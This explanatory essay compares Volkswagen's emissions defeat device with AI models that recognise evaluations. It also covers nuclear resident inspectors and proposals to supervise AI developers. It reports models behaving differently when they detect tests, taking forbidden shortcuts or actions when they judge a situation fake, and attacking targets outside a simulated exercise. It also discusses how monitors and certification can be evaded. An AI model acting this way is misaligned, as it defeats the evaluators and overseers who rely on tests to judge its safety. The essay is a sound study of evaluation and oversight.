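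The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out how diesels performed on American roads, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two cars with the worst emissions were Volkswagens.

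| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another make, with urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) |

The Volkswagen with the NOx trap therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which raises emissions, whereas the engines were already warm in the road tests, so a cold engine could not explain the difference. The team had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

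The third car's result on the hilly route shows that higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory do not prove cheating, since hard driving can overwhelm emissions controls that were designed honestly. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars. California's regulator, CARB, followed up, and on 18 September 2015 the federal regulator, the EPA, formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act by using software that the law prohibits as a "defeat device". EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* both put emissions at up to 40 times the limit. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had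 the software.

### Taking the test out of the laboratory

A week after the accusation, the EPA told all manufacturers in a letter, published in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015), that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own tests. It warned that it might test any car under conditions drivers could expect in normal use, which meant that manufacturers could no longer assume they knew the whole test in advance.

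European officials were already preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesels, covering 6,400 kilometres, and most of the European data came from members of the working group that was drafting the new rules. Since September 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, but in January 2020 the EU lowered this to 1.43 times for new models. Authorities also test cars that customers have been driving, and since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

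The problem extended well beyond Volkswagen. In 2017 the ICCT reported that diesel cars and other light vehicles certified in the laboratory emitted 2.3 times the NOx limit on average in real use. European diesels approved under the road-test rules have generally done much better, and in many independent tests they stayed below even the laboratory limit. But older cars remain in use for years, and the road test covers only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car may still pollute more outside them.

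### What a test result assumes

An inspector tests a product to learn how it will behave in use, so its behaviour under test must represent its behaviour in use. The inspector measures one failure rate and wants to know another:

P(failure | test) and P(failure | use).

More testing gives a better estimate of the failure rate in tests, but it cannot show that the failure rate in use is the same. Volkswagen's cars could have passed the laboratory test every time, however often it was repeated. In the refund example, 299 trials without a failure supported a claim that the agent failed less than 1% of the time, but if the agent behaves differently with real customers, that claim holds only for trials.

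In most older industries, only people can respond to an inspection. The manager of a sausage plant may clean the floor before an inspector arrives, but testing the sausages does not change their bacteria count. Software can respond to an inspection without human help, in every copy sold.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing models 746 records of earlier AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model questions such as whether the conversation served a real need. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another.

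The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the ranking measure used earlier for medical models, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, since Li and colleagues asked them directly. They could also understate models' ability to recognize tests if a model answered dishonestly, which nobody has ruled out. The scores also depend on the choice of records, because every judge rated sessions written by Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

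Other researchers check whether a model shows awareness of being tested without being asked about it. They may read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or use tools that interpret its internal activity. Li and colleagues summarise the two 2025 measurements in the table. The later figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish when they release models, and from commentary on them. The sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for Mythos 5.2.

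| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Runs of tests for scheming in which its reasoning mentioned evaluation | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Stated awareness, early and late in training | 20%, then 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Transcripts with internal signs that it considered it might be in a test | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tests by Apollo Research in which its reasoning expressed awareness | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
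| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Replays of real tasks in which its reasoning expressed awareness | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness seemed to shape a choice | 43% |

The table's rows count different things, so they do not show a trend. Comparisons using a single method do suggest a rise in awareness. Apollo, an independent evaluator, found awareness in 27.7% of samples from the older GPT-5.5 and 41.1% of samples from Astra at the same reasoning effort. The three earlier Claude models that cheema lists scored between 32% and 36% on the measure where Mythos 5.2 scored 43%. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports stated awareness in line with previous models.

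Evaluators who read only what a model writes can miss most of its awareness of being tested. In tests of Mythos Preview, evaluators found clear awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, but the model stated it in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with ranking scores above 0.7.

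### Recognition and changed behaviour

A car that detected a laboratory test but also kept its pollution controls on when driven on the road would have been harmless. Likewise, an AI model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

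The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when inspected is to change only whether it believes it is being inspected. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the runs with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate by a factor of about five. The study was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

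A model can also behave worse when it recognizes a test, because it may decide that a simulation has no victims. Anthropic's investigators interpreted the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly in transcripts already flagged as concerning. In some cases, the model appeared to think it was being tested and behaved well without saying so. In others, it appeared to think the situation was fake and took a forbidden action. Anthropic did not regard these patterns as signs of serious misalignment.

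The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced the same problem when testing Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But models can be wrong about this, and in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before going out of bounds.

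Some evaluators have responded by drawing weaker conclusions. Apollo had three days to test Astra and saw little misbehaviour, but Astra recognised the tests so often that Apollo did not consider the result substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment at all for the same reason.

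Anthropic's figure of 43% suggests that awareness often influenced a choice, but in a critique cheema found the same gap, with little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A comparable report on a car would include how often the software recognised the laboratory but not the car's emissions on the road.

### A defeat device nobody wrote

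Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code, ask who had approved it and prosecute those responsible. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training data can include discussions of AI tests, and developers train it on many tasks graded by a program or another model. A model may score better if it works out what the grader rewards, so training can reinforce the habit. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found OpenAI's o3 reasoning about graders and tests after training meant only to improve its abilities.

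A law against defeat devices would therefore miss much of the problem in AI, because a developer could truthfully say that it had installed nothing. A regulator could require evidence that the model behaves the same whether or not it classifies the situation as a test, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic already asks for this consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Meeting this requirement would mean running experiments like peralice's on many tasks, since a sentence about a benchmark is only one of many possible cues.

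Intent still matters when deciding whom to punish, but it matters less to a customer, who faces the same risk whether a programmer or a training process produced the behaviour.

### The model that customers receive

A test can also mislead when the tested model behaves consistently but customers receive a different model from the one tested. The developer may replace the model without customers noticing, as with the shop's refund agent, or send some requests to another model.

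Some of this switching is open and has a safety purpose. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as potentially dangerous, an older model may take over the conversation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated the earlier Fable 5. Evaluators then had to decide whether to score the named model alone or the whole service. Anthropic tested both for Fable 5.1 and found that switching made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the older models were less well aligned, although they were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

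Handing a small share of requests to an older model can raise the error rate on some subjects much more than it raises the average. Suppose the named model mishandles 2% of requests and the older one 10%. If the older model takes 8% of requests, the average rises only to 2.6%. But the filters hand over requests about subjects such as biology and hacking, so the rate on those subjects could be close to 10%.

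Outsiders can detect undisclosed changes to an AI system by asking it the same questions repeatedly. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The drop showed a large change in behaviour on one kind of question, not a general loss of ability.

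Detecting a substitution requires a trusted copy for comparison. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin could use those. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), they sampled answers from 31 commercial services and found that the answers from 11 could not plausibly have come from the original weights. The test does not show why, but those services might have used a compressed model or different settings. If a model's weights are secret, a regulator would need the developer to deposit a reference copy, which the back-checks of AI audits would also require.

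### After the certificate

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, worked out how much harm can follow a test that ends. The adversary in this result may be an outsider who can tamper with what an AI agent sees, so the agent itself need not be deceptive. The adversary does nothing until the evaluator issues a certificate and then starts to interfere. Four assumptions matter:

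- Until the certificate, everything the evaluator sees has the same statistical pattern as it would without an adversary.
- The adversary can tell when the evaluator has issued the certificate.
- The evaluator cannot withdraw the certificate and stops inspecting.
- The adversary still has access afterwards.

Suppose the certificate allows H further tasks without inspection. A sound system causes a bad event in a share p of tasks, and the adversary can raise this to v. If the evaluator certifies a sound system with probability at least 1 − γ, the adversary can cause at least

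H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

extra bad events on average. The quality of the test does not appear in the formula. A longer or stricter test can postpone the certificate, but as long as sound systems still pass equally often, the adversary can wait. An evaluator could avoid the harm by never certifying anything, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

In simulated banking tasks, Singh compared 48 pairs of runs that continued from the same certified history. When an adversary interfered, the agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks. Without interference, it broke none in the 191 tasks that finished. Singh also tried an adversary that could not see the certificate and received only unreliable hints. Its interference still clustered after certification, but the estimated increase in harm was no longer clearly above zero when Singh counted unfinished tasks in the least favourable way.

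Continued observation changes the result if the observer can also stop the system. Singh's monitor is a version of the betting test for medical models, with p as the expected rate of bad events and α as the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm. When the stake reaches 1/α, it shuts the system down permanently. Because nobody knows how aggressive the adversary will be, the monitor spreads its stake over many possible rates. If p is accurate, the average number of extra bad events over at least eight tasks cannot exceed

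√(½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p)/(4p))) + 1.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a system that breaks a rule in 20% of tasks, or 50% under attack. The calculations assume that a sound system always gets its certificate and that α is 5%.

| Tasks after the certificate | Extra violations without monitoring | Upper limit with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 258 |

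Monitoring helps little over a short period but a great deal over a long one, because the limit grows much more slowly than the number of tasks. In a live experiment, monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. It also shut down 45 of the 48 attacked runs, so the agent completed about half as many tasks. Violations per completed task fell from 50% to 31%.

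The monitor also needs truthful records, and it cannot undo harm that occurs before the alarm. Continued inspection has to cover real use as well. Volkswagen's software could detect each new laboratory test, before or after certification, so repeating that test every year would have found nothing.

### Sampling real use

To test Astra on realistic work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, let Astra continue from there and used another model to simulate software tools' responses. A judge model compared each replay with its original and mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50%.

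OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had expressed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognised tests without saying so. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

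Such failures are so rare that small samples can easily miss them. At Astra's rate of one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, an inspector who examined 1,000 tasks would have a 53% chance of seeing none. Software can examine far more tasks than people can. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitor also reads the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

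Privacy is a harder problem. A car's exhaust reveals little about its driver, but conversations with an AI model can contain medical histories, legal advice and company secrets. OpenAI used its own employees' tasks for the replay, but a regulator that wanted a sample of customers' conversations would need rules on consent, removing names, and who could read the results. Removing names may not be enough, since a detailed description of an illness or a lawsuit can identify someone. The developer could run the regulator's checks on its own computers and release only the totals, but then the regulator would need a way to verify them.

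### Unannounced checks and model internals

An inspector can test an AI system without looking at customers' data by posing as a customer. The West Virginia team drove ordinary cars on public roads, and an AI inspector could open ordinary accounts and submit tasks without warning. This would also test the filters, handovers and instructions that customers encounter. The developer would have less opportunity to prepare, but the model might still detect that a task is a test. In the tests by Li and colleagues, three leading models rated several common benchmarks as very test-like. Realistic tasks take time to write and must be replaced once they become known. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results.

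Inspectors with access to a model's internals could also try to remove such differences in behaviour. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. This was somewhat like disabling the part of Volkswagen's software that recognised the laboratory. The researchers knew the correct result because they had created the difference themselves. An inspector of a commercial model would not know it, and the adjustment might also change other behaviour.

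These methods need the model's weights, which most leading developers keep secret because anyone who stole them could run or modify the model. Outside inspectors could use these methods only with the developer's cooperation, for example by working inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

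## Nuclear plants: resident inspectors and the case for supervising AI companies

American nuclear power plants give government inspectors access similar to an employee's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees the plants, keeps resident inspectors at every one. Some researchers want governments to watch the leading AI companies about as closely, although they base their proposals mainly on how large banks are supervised.

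### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The NRC's predecessor began trying out resident inspectors in June 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by Congress's audit office, describes a trial with two inspectors based where they could cover four sites. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned its first 20 inspectors in 1978. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the agency moved faster, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

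Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC has about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the company to provide them with a private, rent-free office with full access to the plant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The more recent text on FindLaw suggests 250 square feet for the office and requires "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once inspectors have identified themselves and followed the security and radiation precautions. Employees may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so staff have less chance to behave differently for the visit.

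In an ordinary week, a resident inspector reads the control room's logbook, watches operators run the plant, walks through its buildings, and observes tests and repairs. Inspectors also ask employees about safety concerns and check whether the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Staff at a plant typically write several thousand problem reports a year, so inspectors have to choose which ones to follow up. They work some nights and weekends, make the agency's first assessment of any accident, and publish their findings every quarter.

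Residents usually live near the plant, and the NRC (1997) says their objectivity has been a primary concern since the programme began. The agency discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. Residents may not stay at one plant for more than seven years.

### Turning faults into probabilities

Before 2000, the NRC graded plants under a system that many people considered inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to its staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The Reactor Oversight Process replaced that system in April 2000. It covers seven areas, from preventing accidents to guarding the plant against sabotage.

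The process combines company data with inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. Every three months, companies report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns (scrams). Inspectors carry out a minimum programme of "baseline" inspections at every plant. Indicators and inspection findings are both rated green, white, yellow or red.

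For a fault that could contribute to a reactor accident, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the probability of damage to the reactor's core:

added risk = (yearly risk with the fault − yearly risk without it) × share of the year the fault lasted.

Suppose running without an emergency pump for a year would add 1 in 10,000 to the chance of core damage. If the pump is out of order for 18 days, about a twentieth of a year, the added risk is 1 in 200,000, and the finding is white. If nobody notices the failure for three months, the added risk is 1 in 40,000, and the finding is yellow.

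| Colour | Added risk of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the fault, and baseline inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection, which also looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A team examines the plant's safety programmes and management in depth |

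If performance becomes unacceptable, the NRC can order the plant to shut down. The agency uses a calculation to rate faults as different as a jammed valve and a badly trained operator on one scale, so it can decide which deserves more attention.

The process also had a rule for adding up faults, under which several white results could together trigger the response for a yellow one. The inspectors at Boar's Head had no such rule. The NRC abolished its rule in early 2026, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an account by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Three findings of 1 in 500,000 add up to less than the minimum for yellow, which partly supports the change. But three faults in a year may share a cause, such as poor maintenance, that may also have produced faults nobody has found.

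### Acid on the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. About 17 centimetres of steel should have held it in place, but the steel around it was gone, leaving a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining about five millimetres thick had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, and the lining had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

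The cause was boric acid, which the plant dissolves in its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in the tube, and the acid had corroded the steel. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the damage was preventable. The agency and the industry had known about such corrosion for decades, but they expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. Tests had shown that wet acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through the lid in 20 months, but few people at the NRC knew of the results.

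Resident inspectors were at the plant throughout. The senior one learned of acid deposits on the lid in spring 2000, almost two years before the discovery, but did not tell his supervisor or investigate. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that inspectors also knew deposits were clogging the plant's air monitors. They did not realise what these signs could mean. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had passed the information on, the agency would not have acted unless it had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

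Both reviews also found fault higher up. The NRC rated FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Its regional managers were busy with other plants that had known problems. FirstEnergy had tolerated worn equipment, left leaks unrepaired and treated symptoms rather than causes to avoid interrupting production.

The discovery began at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, where engineers found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube in spring 2001. The NRC asked all similar plants to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant's next refuelling stop. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002 instead. The NRC had estimated that the risk of waiting was above the level it normally accepts, and GAO's consultants found that this estimate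 was too low.

GAO blamed the delay partly on a lack of guidance. The NRC had no written procedure for deciding when to shut a plant, so it used one meant for amending licences, and it took more than a year to give its reasons. In its first 28 years, the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. It rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance for shutdowns, saying its existing guidance was sufficient. But it endorsed all but two of its own task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

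### Fewer inspections and a weaker regulator

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens". From July 2025, inspectors needed to complete only the minimum number of checks under each procedure, rather than the typical number. In March 2026 the commissioners approved much larger cuts, which together with the earlier ones reduce baseline inspection by 38%. According to NRC staff figures in Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), inspection at a typical site falls from about 2,000 hours a year, roughly one person's working year, to 1,245.

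Plants keep their two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists. The cuts fall most heavily on those specialists. Engineering inspections took 280 hours a year, and the staff proposed cutting that to 175. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided that the 175-hour inspection should happen only every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. Resident inspectors are generalists, and the problem at Davis-Besse was that they did not recognise what they saw, so losing specialists could matter more than the number of hours suggests. The commissioners did call for extra training.

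The NRC says its security inspections will use about half as many resources as before. The agency used to stage mock attacks on plants with its own equipment and attackers. After the current three-year cycle, it will watch exercises that the companies run.

The NRC's staff justified the cuts with 25 years of data. Events that made core damage more likely have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and scrams since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the first five years. The yearly average of findings more serious than green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. The scram count is good evidence because a shutdown is obvious whether or not an inspector is looking. But plants became safer under close inspection, so the data does not show how safe they will be with less. Every operating site has had residents since 1981, so there is no comparison group. The agency plans to assess the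 combined effect of its changes by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines.

Its independence has also shrunk. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, traces part of the pressure on nuclear regulators to AI companies' demand for electricity. Staff can now make most changes to the oversight process without a vote of the commissioners, and may announce these changes in notes that are not always public. A future cut could therefore attract much less attention than the one in March 2026.

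### Lessons that researchers draw from nuclear power

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but most concern weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group, which Hatz describes as relatively new, concerns anything like resident inspectors.

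Writers in that group treat the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible templates for an AI regulator. They recommend a single outside body with technical expertise to oversee development and testing as well as deployment. Some would make developers show that their risks stay below set thresholds, as nuclear operators must. Others would let private firms audit a company's governance and security, while government staff evaluate the models whose safety matters most.

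The support for these recommendations is mostly historical and indirect. Some of the works study a single case in detail and others compare several industries, but we can't observe how the same plants would have operated without inspectors. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so her sample leaves out anyone who examined the analogy and found nothing to recommend. She lists well-known differences between AI and nuclear technology: software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the risks.

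She argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, provides examples of arrangements that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Those are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but a government deciding whether to put inspectors in AI companies needs to know whether the arrangement would work there.

### What an AI supervisor would do

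In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills proposed that governments supervise the companies that build the most advanced models. Supervision gives officials the right to collect private information and discretion over how to act on it. Wills would reserve it for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks advanced AI meets all three conditions.

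In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how supervision might work. The law would forbid companies to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could then ask for more documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that companies use internally.

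Michael Bennett builds on this with what he calls "dedicated continuous supervision". It is continuous because supervisors receive information all the time, through frequent reports, automated data, unscheduled questions and regular meetings. American bank supervisors, for example, may ask an executive, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" It is dedicated because each company has its own team, which learns how that company works.

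Bennett gives five conditions for such an expensive arrangement. Companies must have reason to game fixed rules, be hard for outsiders to understand, and change too quickly for occasional inspections. The potential harm must be large enough to justify the cost, and there must be few enough companies to give each one a team of inspectors. He thinks AI developers meet these conditions, though he is unsure what makes some industries more prone to gaming than others.

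The argument about speed is strong because pre-release tests cannot catch a danger that arises while a company is developing a model or using it internally for research. The argument about gaming holds for managers, who cannot easily prepare for a question that a supervisor has not yet thought of, but it is weaker for models that can recognise a test.

### Banks as the closer model

Bennett considers banking a more instructive comparison for AI than nuclear power, though nuclear power seems the obvious one because of its potential for catastrophe. Nuclear inspectors have to be near pumps and pipes, whereas bank supervisors mostly read documents and data, which they can do from anywhere. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff in the largest banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI supervision to be mostly remote, with visits for close examination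 of a model's internals.

The table gives Bennett's numbers of plants and companies and applies the staffing of bank supervision to AI.

| | Number | Government staff |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 54 | At least 2 residents each, from about 150 in the whole programme |
| Largest US bank groups, 2014 | 8 | 15 to 20 each, or 120 to 160 in all |
| US companies at the frontier of AI | 3 to 6 | 45 to 120 in all, at the same rate as the banks |

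Finding 120 people with the right skills would be difficult, but the NRC's resident programme is larger than that. Fees from the AI companies could pay for them, just as fees from nuclear companies covered about 87% of the NRC's 2004 budget. Unlike the plants in Gujarat that hired their own auditors, nuclear companies cannot choose who inspects them or negotiate the price.

Bank supervisors look first at how a bank manages its risks, and examine the underlying data when an answer seems incomplete or misleading. Supervisors of an AI developer might begin with how the company decides that a model is safe to release, then try to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. Even a large team of supervisors depends on the company to select and organise most of what it reads, so managers could hide a problem. Bennett replies that every other form of regulation has this weakness, and usually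 gives regulators fewer rights to request more information.

Bank supervision has also failed at times. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors studied banks one at a time and neglected how one bank's trouble could spread to others. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve. As at Boar's Head, officials had recorded the problems without forcing the company to fix them in time.

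Some of the companies prefer another idea from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the brokers it polices and overseen by a government agency. Thomas (2026) proposed an equivalent for AI in April 2026, and reports that Google adopted the structure in June and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. Such a body might more easily pay salaries that attract experts. But it would depend on the industry more than a government supervisor would, which increases the risk of capture.

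### Capture and its remedies

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. An official may hope for a better-paid job at the company, or may come to see things as its staff do after years of working beside them. Supervision is especially vulnerable to capture because officials have wide discretion and use much of it in secret.

Wills lists several remedies. Supervisors could switch to supervising a different company at least every five years and wait several years before taking a job with one they supervised. They could do more of their work away from the company, and other agencies could review their decisions. They could also carry out "horizontal" examinations, which cover one question across several companies.

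The drawback of rotation is that supervisors take their knowledge of the company with them. If a new supervisor needs a year to understand a company, a fifth of a five-year posting is spent learning. In AI, five years may also be too long to keep a fresh perspective. A supervisor who joined a developer's team in early 2022 would have arrived before ChatGPT was released and would only now be approaching the five-year limit.

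A waiting period makes recruitment harder. Ernst (2023) summarises a history of early American bank supervision in which the government could hire capable examiners at low pay because they expected to work in banking later. Trained bankers were scarce, and the examiners took their expertise with them when they left, which the history describes as "regulatory schooling" more than capture. AI companies pay far more than governments do, so a long waiting period could leave the supervisor with few qualified applicants. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some people anyway.

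Davis-Besse gives the strongest support to horizontal examinations. The resident inspectors saw signs of the leak for years without recognising them, and the cavity was found because the NRC compared similar plants after the cracks at Oconee. Rotation might have helped by bringing in someone who knew about acid corrosion, but neither review blamed the failure on inspectors being too friendly with the company. An AI supervisor who finds that one developer's monitoring software misses a certain kind of misbehaviour could likewise ask every other developer to test for it.

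### Access as a security risk

Each supervisor with access to a model's weights, or to the company's security plans, is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Wills acknowledges that supervisors would become targets. To limit this risk, Bennett says they should examine model internals only at the company's offices and never take a copy away.

That protects the weights but conflicts with one remedy for capture, moving work away from the company. It also leaves supervisors dependent on the company's computers for their most sensitive tests. A government could have a few people examine weights on site while most of the team reads reports and less sensitive data elsewhere. The off-site material would still need protection, since notes on how a developer's safeguards fail could also help an attacker.

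### Discretion without a measure of risk

The NRC can compare a broken pump with a poorly trained operator because it can estimate how much each one adds to the probability of core damage. Nobody can do the same for a flaw in an AI model. Bennett concedes that AI has no agreed measure like this, but sees that as a reason to give supervisors more discretion. If nobody knows yet which numbers matter, fixed limits may be wrong, and officials can adjust as they learn.

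The argument is reasonable for the early years, but the history of nuclear regulation counts against relying on discretion for long. The NRC replaced its older grading system because that system left too much to judgement. Even under the colour system, inspectors had to decide whether a small fault was worth recording, and regional offices differed widely in how many they recorded. The gap between offices was widest in 2013 and narrowed after training.

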